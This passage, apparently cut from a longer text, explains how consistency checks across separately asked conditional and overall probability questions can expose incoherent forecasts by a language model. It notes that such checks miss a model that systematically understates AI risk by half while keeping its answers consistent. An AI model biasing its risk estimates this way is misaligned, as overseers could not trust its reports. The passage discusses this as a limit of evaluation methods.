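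With-and-without questions allow another check. If a model gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance overall, a 1.5% chance if AI reaches some ability and a 0.4% chance if it doesn't, the answers can't all be right, because the overall figure has to lie between the other two. A tester can ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. The experiments on the Polish invasion needed separate groups because people remember their earlier answers.

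Such tests could cover thousands of sets of questions in a day, but they detect only contradictions. A model that always estimated AI risk at half its true value, and adjusted its totals to match, would pass every test. Lowering the 40% or raising either of the other two figures could remove the contradiction in the model's blackout estimates, but choosing between these corrections would require evidence about power grids.
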